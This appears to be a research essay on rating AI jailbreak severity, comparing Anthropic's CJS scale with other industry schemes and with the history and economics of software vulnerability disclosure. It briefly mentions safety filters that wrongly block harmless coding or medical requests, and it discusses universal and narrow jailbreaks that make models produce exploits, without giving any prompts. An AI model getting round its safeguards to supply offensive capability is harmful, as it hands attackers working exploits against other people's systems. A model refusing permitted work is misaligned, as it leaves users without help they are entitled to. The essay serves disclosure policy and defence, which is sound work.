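Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn knowledge of the method into a working attack. A method that succeeds on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), by the security researcher Chema Alonso, stresses that a method someone can automate into a reliable tool is much more dangerous than one only an expert can operate.

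Skill here means skill with language models. Hacking skill is covered under capability gain, and a jailbreak can rate high on one axis and low on the other. For example, a method might take a prompting specialist a week to get working but then produce exploits that would impress a professional hacker.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A method gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It can score 0 if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an intermediate level for methods that a standard red-team exercise (a planned attack on one's own system) would find.

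### From the scores to a level

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so a CJS-4 finding should be far more than twice as serious as a CJS-2 finding.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the method is. In every other case, the grader may use judgement to raise the provisional level but may never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, one that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings, and a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software.

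Mitchell reports examples in which Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a CJS-0 rating to a harmless example of SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, because it comes from common tutorials.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

To show how the scale works, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw at different times. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a great many Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

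Two of the three scenarios are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak therefore gives attackers a new capability and gets a more severe rating. In the other scenario, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three scenarios, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

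The drop does not seem to break the rule against lowering a level, because that rule limits the grader's discretion, not recalculation from new facts. But a rating needs a date, because it could fall to CJS-0 during a year's wait for a repair without anyone having fixed anything. CJS-0 means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers could already do. People can still get hurt, since attackers can still use Log4Shell against servers whose owners never updated them.

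A jailbreak's rating depends heavily on what the grader includes in the baseline. Suppose the same jailbreak works on five companies' models. Each company could point to the other four and claim that its own model adds nothing. All five would then rate the jailbreak CJS-0, although together they had given attackers a capability that no earlier tool provided. Anthropic reasonably includes other widely available AI models in the baseline, but graders should count hosted models only as they behave with their filters intact.

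### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic already uses CJS to rate the reports it receives through its programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, according to El lado del mal. A similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, gained wider backing later in 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

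Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the framework, which has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, that closely match the axes of CJS. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The grader adds severity and likelihood to reach a final rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, and 3 for scope if it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without being redesigned.

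Adding scores can rank a less serious jailbreak above a more serious one. A well-known trick that offers slightly more than existing tools could score 1 for gain and 3 each for scope, deployment and discovery, a total of 10. A secret method that releases a model's full offensive ability for one narrow purpose might score 3 for gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 5. The forum treats capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should prevent at least the worst of these reversals. CJS offers less protection because only a gain of exactly zero overrides its sum, although a grader could still use their judgement to raise the secret method's level.

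The forum also stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that vendors should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### How publication changes a rating

Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a way to make a hosted model identify serious flaws in several kinds of business software, flaws that public tools would mostly miss. She tells only the vendor. On the CJS scale, the discoverability of her method is 0. If she then publishes it before the vendor has a repair, discoverability rises to its maximum, although the model behaves exactly as it did the day before. Using the forum's range of 0 to 3 and a plain sum, the scores might be:

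| Stage | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports privately | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| She publishes the method | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| She also publishes a tool that automates it | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Free tools find the same flaws | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

On the CJS scale, publishing a tool would change the rating for ease of weaponization, but publishing the method alone would not, because graders score that axis as if the attacker already has the method.

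A weakness's severity score therefore depends partly on whether its finder has published it. It makes sense to treat a public method as more urgent, since attackers can already use it. But a vendor that fixes weaknesses strictly in order of total score will put off private reports because their finders kept quiet, which gives finders who notice this a reason to threaten publication.

A score of 0 for discoverability is also partly a guess. The vendor may know that this researcher has told nobody else, but not whether someone else has found the same method. Because the method took four months of specialist work to find, that is less likely than if it had taken an afternoon. The vendor could calculate the rating twice, once with the current scores and once with discoverability at its maximum. The difference would show how much of the present safety depends on the method staying secret, which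 would help the vendor set an embargo.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Before CJS, discussions of severity focused mostly on how many kinds of request a jailbreak worked for. Anthropic now describes three grades based on its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak typically unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that Anthropic actually wants to prevent, but its severity is usually low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak is the most worrying.

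These grades are quick to use, but they can mislead. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give an attacker nothing that a search engine wouldn't, and CJS would then put it at level 0. A narrow jailbreak would score 0 for breadth, even though it may produce a vulnerability in software that much of the internet depends on. The rule that lets graders raise a level exists partly for this kind of case.

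### Factors that other schemes use

In their October 2026 benchmark for the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple and colleagues decide what to publish based on severity, transferability, scalability, patchability and possible downstream consequences. They do not use these factors to calculate a score. CJS has no axis for transferability, which is whether an attack that works on one model also works on others, although a method that works on every vendor's model is harder to contain than one that works on a single model. In CJS, patchability is only a reason to raise the level, but it may be the most important factor for open-weight models.

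For each category of harm, Maple and colleagues also considered whether the damage could be undone, whether the content has any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether attackers lack mainly information or mainly materials. The last question is close to capability gain, because a jailbreak that repeats instructions changes little for an attacker who already has them but can't get the ingredients. Maple and colleagues judged each category by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm.

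CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks measures how dangerous the released content is, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. CJS has no separate axis for depth, which matters because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

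0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives transferability an explicit weight. Its score, called JEF, runs from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is how flexible it is across subjects, and FD is how dangerous its output is. A jailbreak's score rises by 3.2 points if it turns out to affect all the tested vendors and models rather than one vendor in five and two models in ten. Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that the tests cover drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright, all of which are outside the scope of CJS. But the tests measure how much prohibited content the model produces, and the formula doesn't account for what attackers could get elsewhere, so a jailbreak could score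 well even if its output is available in an ordinary library book.

The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Factor | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what it releases | Capability gain | Unlocks | Dangerousness | Severity |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | Flexibility | – |
| Ease of obtaining or repeating it | Weaponization, discoverability | Diffusion | – | Scalability |
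| Length of task | – | Depth | – | – |
| Other models affected | – | – | Vendors and models | Transferability |
| Difficulty of repair | Reason to raise the level | – | – | Patchability |

### Harms that CJS does not count

None of the four CJS axes depends on how many people use the affected model. This is defensible for cyberattacks, because most victims don't use the model and one attacker with access may be enough, but it would be a serious gap in a scale for other harms. If a filter stops blocking encouragement of self-harm in one language, the people in danger are the users themselves, so the severity depends partly on how many there are.

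CJS levels don't account for wrongly blocked requests. A filter that refused every medical question in Somali would have a capability gain of zero because it would give attackers nothing. A new classifier that Anthropic trained in June blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A vendor that assessed such a repair only by CJS levels would record the improved blocking but miss the increase in wrongly flagged requests.

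The rating also leaves out the setting in which a model works. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the example of one jailbreak that works both on a customer-service chatbot and on a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems, where it is far more dangerous. A developer often can't know how its customers have connected the model, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for itself. Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, based on what happened with CVSS.

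There is also no axis for evidence of real attacks, although Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. A grader could raise the level when there is such evidence. For software, a separate system called EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days, using data on past and current attacks. A comparable estimate for jailbreaks would need vendors to share what they see in their traffic.

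### Who does the grading

Developers generally grade jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic, for example, decides awards at its sole discretion in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers its constitutional classifiers. It uses an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

There are good reasons to let the developer grade. It can compare the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards, search its records for other people using the same method, and check the report against others it has received in confidence. A grader needs much of this information to apply CJS properly. Grading in-house is also fast and limits how many people see dangerous output.

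*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a motive to understate severity. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak damages that claim. Severity rubrics are often secret and differ between companies, so a finding that one developer treats as an emergency may barely interest another. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute the severity of findings even from well-connected testers.

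Similar doubts apply to the scale itself. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most, but sees the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security guidance, to maintain any common scale, because OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the developers would still have a say in the scale without controlling it.

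Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join it and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a finding qualifies as high severity. Ideally, a finder who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to sign off on any override, and overrides would appear in published statistics, so habitually grading too low would hurt a developer's public reputation. In the longer term, they want a third-party clearinghouse to do the grading.

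CNAS would give the task to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and test it on models from across the industry before judging its severity. These tests would help settle whether other models can already do the same thing. But the National Security Agency also conducts its own hacking operations, so it is not a neutral judge of offensive tools, and a finder outside the United States may not want to send it anything.

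A published rubric with a right of appeal looks like the most practical of these proposals, because the developer could still grade quickly and an outsider would need to see only disputed cases. The CJS rule against lowering a level already offers some protection, but it applies only after the grader has chosen the four scores. A developer that wanted to play down a finding would do best to argue that existing tools already provide the same capability, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. Appeals should therefore concentrate on that score. An independent expert could check it without access to the developer's internal systems by giving the same tasks to the tools and weaker models that the developer named.

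## Publish or withhold: what software security argued and measured

Publishing a jailbreak raises its score on a scale such as CJS because more attackers can then use it. Publication may also push the vendor to fix the weakness sooner, a benefit the scale leaves out. Locksmiths debated much the same question in the 1850s. People in software security have argued for decades about which effect is larger, and since the early 2000s economists have tried to measure both.

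### Hobbs and the unpickable locks

Alfred Charles Hobbs, who had come to Britain to represent an American lock-making firm, picked two famous British locks during the Great Exhibition of 1851. Chubb's "detector lock" took him less than half an hour, though Chubb disputed the result. The other took him 51 hours. It had stood for decades in the London shop window of Bramah & Co., beside an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could pick it. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) traces the public contests that followed, in which lock-makers attacked each other's products.

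The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), by Hobbs and George Dodd and edited by Charles Tomlinson, answers the objection that open discussion of weak locks taught thieves their trade. It argues that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, whereas honest owners lacked this knowledge. The book compares the lock-picking contests to press reports about watered-down milk, which taught milkmen nothing new but made their customers more careful.

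This defence of publicity assumes that attackers already know about the weakness and that owners will act on the news. The second assumption proved weak. Churchill finds that the contests improved lock design less than many had hoped. The old warded lock, which a simple hook could open, remained common throughout the century because it was cheap. Hobbs also sold his own locks, just as many people who later found software vulnerabilities sold security products.

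### Bugtraq and the 45-day deadline

In its early years, CERT/CC kept a vulnerability secret until the vendor had a fix. According to Schneier (2001), in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, a vendor could postpone publication indefinitely by doing nothing, so many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years. He also reports that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

Frustrated researchers began posting full details on public mailing lists, above all Bugtraq, which started in 1993. The computer press picked up the stories, and vendors hurried to produce patches. Attackers also read the lists, and some wrote exploits (programs that use a vulnerability to break in) from the details. Sometimes the researchers supplied the exploit themselves.

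In October 2000, CERT/CC changed its policy to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Hernan (2000) announced the change on Bugtraq in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is still in force. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that this is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. It also says the centre doesn't simply wait for the fix because, without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. The centre publishes sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

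### Culp's "information anarchy"

A year after CERT/CC's change, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the publication of exploits. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) begins with five worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers) that had caused billions of dollars of damage in the past year. Each used a vulnerability that someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting, and some reused the published code and file names.

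Culp then disputes three arguments for publishing such instructions. The first is that administrators need them to protect their networks. Culp replies that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as a patient can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. The second is that a public exploit frightens people into patching. Culp points out that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed them. The third is that publicity makes vendors more responsive. Culp replies that vendors will stop being open about vulnerabilities if openness always leads to attacks.

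Culp thought that once a patch was ready, researchers should publish which products the vulnerability affected, what damage it could do, and how users could protect themselves. But he compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, replied that Culp had missed "the fact that the movie house is on fire".

Schneier gave the fullest reply, built on what he called the window of exposure. On a graph of the danger from one vulnerability over time, the window is the area under the curve. The danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability, and rises steeply once someone writes a tool that unskilled attackers can use. It falls when the vendor releases a patch, though never to zero, because many people don't install it. Both sides want to shrink the area but disagree about whether secrecy or publicity does it better.

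Schneier argued for publicity partly because the person who publishes a vulnerability may not be the first to find it. Attackers sometimes share a vulnerability for months before the vendor hears of it. Publication also makes it hard for a vendor to deny the problem. When the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in an Intel system for protecting digital video, he withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical", and buyers had no way to judge who was right. Schneier also argued that demonstration code is the only way to check that a patch works.

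The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier wanted finders to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He also opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily repair them and an attack would do serious harm.

The worms Culp cited are good evidence against releasing exploits for vulnerabilities that many users haven't patched, but they don't show that vendors would have written those patches without the threat of publicity. Schneier claimed that full disclosure had made vendors responsive, but he compared the industry before and after a decade in which the internet grew enormously, and that growth could also explain the change. To settle the dispute, someone had to measure how much publication speeds up repair, how many attacks it adds, and how often attackers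 already know about the vulnerability.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Fixed deadlines became the usual compromise. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, set the best-known one, which gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. In early 2015 the team published details of Apple and Microsoft flaws that the companies had not fixed in time. After this caused controversy, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

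Since 2021, Google Project Zero has also given users time to install the patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team publishes details 30 days after a patch that meets the 90-day deadline, so a patch on day 83 means publication on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, unless it has granted the grace period. The deadline is 7 days instead of 90 when attackers are already using the vulnerability.

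In July 2025 Google Project Zero started a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver quickly, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer adds the fix to an update. With early notice, the manufacturer knows to ask for the fix. Willis concedes that some vendors will get unwelcome attention for problems that only they can fix. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) gave the change a mixed review.

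OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers vulnerabilities the company finds in other people's software, commits to no strict timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if attackers are using the vulnerability or the vendor fails to act diligently. A vendor that stalls therefore can't predict when OpenAI will publish.

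### When disclosure helps defenders more

The law professor Peter Swire started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles them by treating the help that disclosure gives to attackers and the help that it gives to defenders as separate quantities. That yields four cases:

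| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

A fort's hidden trap works best against the first attacker. If attackers can easily try again, they learn where the trap is, and hiding it soon stops being useful. Swire argues that much of computer security faces this kind of repeated attack, because anyone can probe a firewall or a copy of a popular program thousands of times. Swire's early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), distinguished first-time from repeated attacks the month before Culp's essay.

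Disclosure is also more useful when the people who must fix a weakness can't be warned in secret or ordered to act. An army can do both with its own units, but a software vendor with millions of customers can do neither. Still, Swire thinks advocates of openness assume too easily that attackers learn little from disclosure, that it improves the design of defences, and that the improved defences reach everyone. Culp's unpatched servers are a counterexample to the last assumption.

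Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list to Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between cybersecurity and physical security. He pointed out that people notice when someone has stolen a chair but may not notice when someone has broken into their computer. If he is right, a vendor that relies on secrecy may not find out when that secrecy has failed.

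### The best deadline, and whether to look at all

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) used a mathematical model to study how long a deadline should be. In the model, a public-minded planner such as CERT/CC sets a protected period, during which the vulnerability stays secret, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor tends to patch later than would be best for society, because a fast patch costs it more and much of the damage from a late one falls on customers. The planner can get an earlier patch by shortening the protected period, which makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

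Arora and his co-authors also use the model to address the complaint that deadlines produce careless patches. They show that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. They also consider workarounds, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. If some users can protect themselves this way, the planner can publish earlier, which puts more pressure on the vendor. But users who can't apply the workaround may then suffer more, and total harm can rise.

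Eric Rescorla questioned whether researchers should look for vulnerabilities at all. When a well-meaning researcher finds one, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers learn about the vulnerability and use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. When attackers find it first, they use it secretly for a while before it becomes public and the same sequence follows. The researcher's work therefore prevents the secret attacks, but it leads to attacks after disclosure that might never have happened.

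Write p for the chance that attackers would ever have found the vulnerability. On Rescorla's reasoning, finding it does good only if

p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage.

p has to be above 50% if the two phases do equal damage, and above 90% if the public phase does nine times as much. The public phase can do a lot of its damage early. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the first year's exploits occur in the first three months.

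Looking for vulnerabilities could still be useful if each repair left noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla examined when people reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems and could not rule out that the reporting rate stayed constant for years, as it would if the supply were practically inexhaustible. He chose assumptions that favoured finding a benefit where he could, which makes the negative result more striking.

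However, failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none, and later data suggested that there was one. Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security, and found that reports of vulnerabilities present in the code from the start became less frequent. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment also criticised the statistical models that researchers used for such questions, partly because many of the terms had no agreed definition.

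Rescorla's argument applies most directly to people deciding whether to start looking for vulnerabilities. Someone who already knows of one can still keep it secret, and whether that is wise depends on how likely attackers are to find it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and reaches a similar result, that disclosure through an update can be the best policy only if the hacker needs few resources to search for unknown vulnerabilities.

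### Counting days of exposure

A simple model shows how much depends on that likelihood. Suppose attackers have the same chance λ of finding a secret vulnerability each day, and that once they find it they use it until the vendor repairs it. If it stays open and secret for T days, the expected number of days on which attackers can use it is

T − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ.

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of discovering the vulnerability on their own. If the finder tells nobody and the vulnerability stays open for 90 days, the formula gives about 31 days of exposure. If the finder publishes at once and the vendor repairs it on day 14, exposure lasts 14 days because attackers know from the beginning. If the finder reports it privately and the vendor repairs it on day 14, exposure is about 1 day.

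A day of public exposure is usually worse than a day of secret exposure because more attackers take part. Ninety days of silence gives an expected 31 days of secret exposure, against 14 days of public exposure after publication, so publication does less harm only if it multiplies attacks by less than about 2.2. If the daily chance that an attacker finds the weakness independently is 0.1%, silence gives about 4 days of exposure instead of 31. Below roughly 0.4% a day, silence does less harm even if publication attracts no extra attackers.

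The private report does much better in both cases, but only because the model assumes the same repair date as for publication. Schneier complained that vendors delay acting on private reports. Suppose publication would produce a repair in 14 days and attract no extra attackers. If attackers had a 1% daily chance of finding the weakness themselves, a private report would still be better if the vendor took less than about 58 days. If publication doubled the attacks, that limit would rise to about 85 days. With a 0.1% daily chance and no extra attackers, it would be about 170 days. A deadline can enforce such a limit, and the right length depends on how quickly attackers are likely to find the same weakness.

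Other assumptions are just as doubtful. The model leaves out any harm from silence after day 90, although an unreported vulnerability may stay open for years. It measures harm in days, although one day may be enough to rob a bank. It also assumes that everyone installs the patch immediately. When they don't, attackers can learn about the vulnerability from the patch, which adds to the harm from both publication and private reporting but not from silence.

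### Faster patches and more attacks

The best-known study of vendors' behaviour supports Schneier. Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, to see when vendors released patches and whether the vulnerability was already public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance without disclosure were a steady 1% a day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

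The researchers could not randomly assign which vulnerabilities became public. Finders may have been more willing to publish those that were easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect. The data also come from the early 2000s, when fewer vendors had dedicated staff to handle reports. The effect is still large and in the direction the theory predicts.

Attackers also respond to disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records of files downloaded by 11 million computers around the world for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities. They then checked whether any of these files had appeared before the vulnerability became public. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used this way. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

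The 312 days support Schneier's point that attackers may know about a vulnerability long before the vendor does, while the increase in attacks after disclosure supports Culp's. Almost all of the range for that increase is above the model's factor of 2.2. But the figures can't be used directly in the model, because the study counted attacks rather than damage, and someone with a secret vulnerability tends to save it for valuable targets. The study also included only vulnerabilities that attackers had already found, so it can't show how publication affects one that they would otherwise have missed.

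A patch can itself set off attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that when a vendor patched a previously unpublished vulnerability, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed.

### Two estimates of rediscovery

In 2017 two studies tried to measure how often different people find the same vulnerability, and their answers were far apart.

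At RAND, an American research institute, Ablon and Bogart obtained data on about 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They searched public sources for each underlying vulnerability to see whether an outsider had since found and disclosed it. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's vulnerabilities in a typical year, and less than 1% in a typical 90-day period. On average, 6.9 years passed between a vulnerability's discovery and its disclosure.

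Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often a second person independently reported the same software vulnerability. They used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. Between 15% and 20% had at least two discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the share was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies looked at different populations. The private group needed vulnerabilities that would last, so it probably kept ones that were hard to find. Android and the browsers attract large numbers of researchers, many of whom use similar tools and hope for a reward. Neither study counts attackers who find a vulnerability and tell nobody, although they matter most. The rate for attackers could be higher than these figures because they hide their finds,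 or lower because fewer of them may be searching.

If attackers found vulnerabilities at the rates in the two studies, the exposure model would give the following expected days of exposure.

| Daily chance | Silent for 90 days | Silent for a year | Private report, repair on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% (RAND, yearly rate) | 0.6 | 10.5 | under 0.1 |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 4 | 59 | 0.1 |
| 0.25% (Android, 90-day rate) | 9 | 125 | 0.2 |
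| 1% (illustration) | 31 | 268 | 0.9 |

Even at the Android rate, 90 days of silence do less harm than the 14 days that follow immediate publication. A year of silence does far more harm than those 14 days at the Android rate, and slightly less at RAND's. These measurements give little support to publishing on the first day, and they support permanent silence only for vulnerabilities that are very hard to find. A private report followed by a prompt repair does the least harm in every case, though its advantage is small for the vulnerabilities that are hardest to find.

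### The strain of AI-driven bug finding in 2026

All these measurements date from when people did most of the searching. In 2026 language models became good enough at finding vulnerabilities to change the rate. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, says that AI-written reports were mostly worthless at first but improved markedly a few months into the year. The maintainers of open-source projects now hear about the same vulnerability from a dozen finders who ran the same tools at around the same time.

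Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day deadline no longer makes sense. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports his view that it rests on four assumptions that have all failed. The first is that the person who finds a bug is probably the only one who has spotted it. When Anand reported a serious payment flaw to a company in late April, its staff told him he was the eleventh person to do so in about six weeks.

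One such story is weak evidence about the average vulnerability, since people retell collisions, not the reports that nobody duplicated, but it does show how frequent rediscovery changes the calculation. Ten further reports in six weeks is about one every four days. If attackers found the flaw at only a tenth of that rate, about 2.4% a day, a repair on day 90 would leave roughly 53 days of exposure on average, and a repair on day 14 about 2.

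Embargoes have also become harder to keep. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on a pair of vulnerabilities known as Dirty Frag. By Anand's account, an unrelated person published details of one of them within hours. Kim released his own write-up and exploit after consulting the distributors, none of which had a patch ready. Microsoft saw limited attacks within a day.

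*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message that Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, had sent to a security mailing list the week before. Stanley wondered whether embargoes were worth the trouble. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find anything a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. He also worried that AI companies might train on users' prompts, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret fix could make the vulnerability easier for the next user to find.

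The speed of attacks after a patch has also changed. Anand used AI to turn a published patch for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour. The exploit could only crash a test application on his own machine, so it doesn't prove that harder exploits can be built as quickly. But Project Zero's policy of waiting 30 days after a patch to publish details helps only against attackers who can't work out those details from the patch. If AI does that for them, the delay mostly keeps the explanation from defenders.

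Anand wants vendors to repair critical vulnerabilities immediately and researchers to push for the shortest possible embargo. The model supports shorter deadlines more clearly than abandoning embargoes. Even at 2.4% a day, a private report with a repair on day 14 leaves about 2 days of exposure, while immediate publication leaves 14. The benefit of reporting privately disappears if the repair is slow, and the flood of reports slows it further because maintainers have to sort through duplicates before they can fix anything.

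Aniszczyk and colleagues still count coordinated disclosure among the fundamentals that AI has not changed, and concentrate on making repairs faster. They ask finders to include a proposed patch and test cases with the report. They also want maintainers to have the same AI tools as finders, and time to learn them, so that the tools can help weed out duplicate reports. Walton made a similar suggestion in his reply to Stanley, but warned that a project relying on AI this way would need very thorough tests, because people might not look closely at every change.

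## Publish or withhold: how AI safety filters differ

The case for reporting software vulnerabilities privately depends on a working repair, but a report about a safety filter may not lead to one. A more general concept from philosophy is the information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

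A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs, and sometimes knowing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public discussion of the most effective ones shortens the search.

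A jailbreak's exact prompt is data, while a description of the kind of request the filter misses is an idea. A news story about an old jailbreak that still works draws attention to it, so the fact that it is already public only partly justifies repeating it.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as dangerous. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious the harms are, and he leaves open whether societies should restrict some research or commit themselves to openness. His catalogue is useful for identifying what could go wrong with a publication, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

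### Why Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to differ

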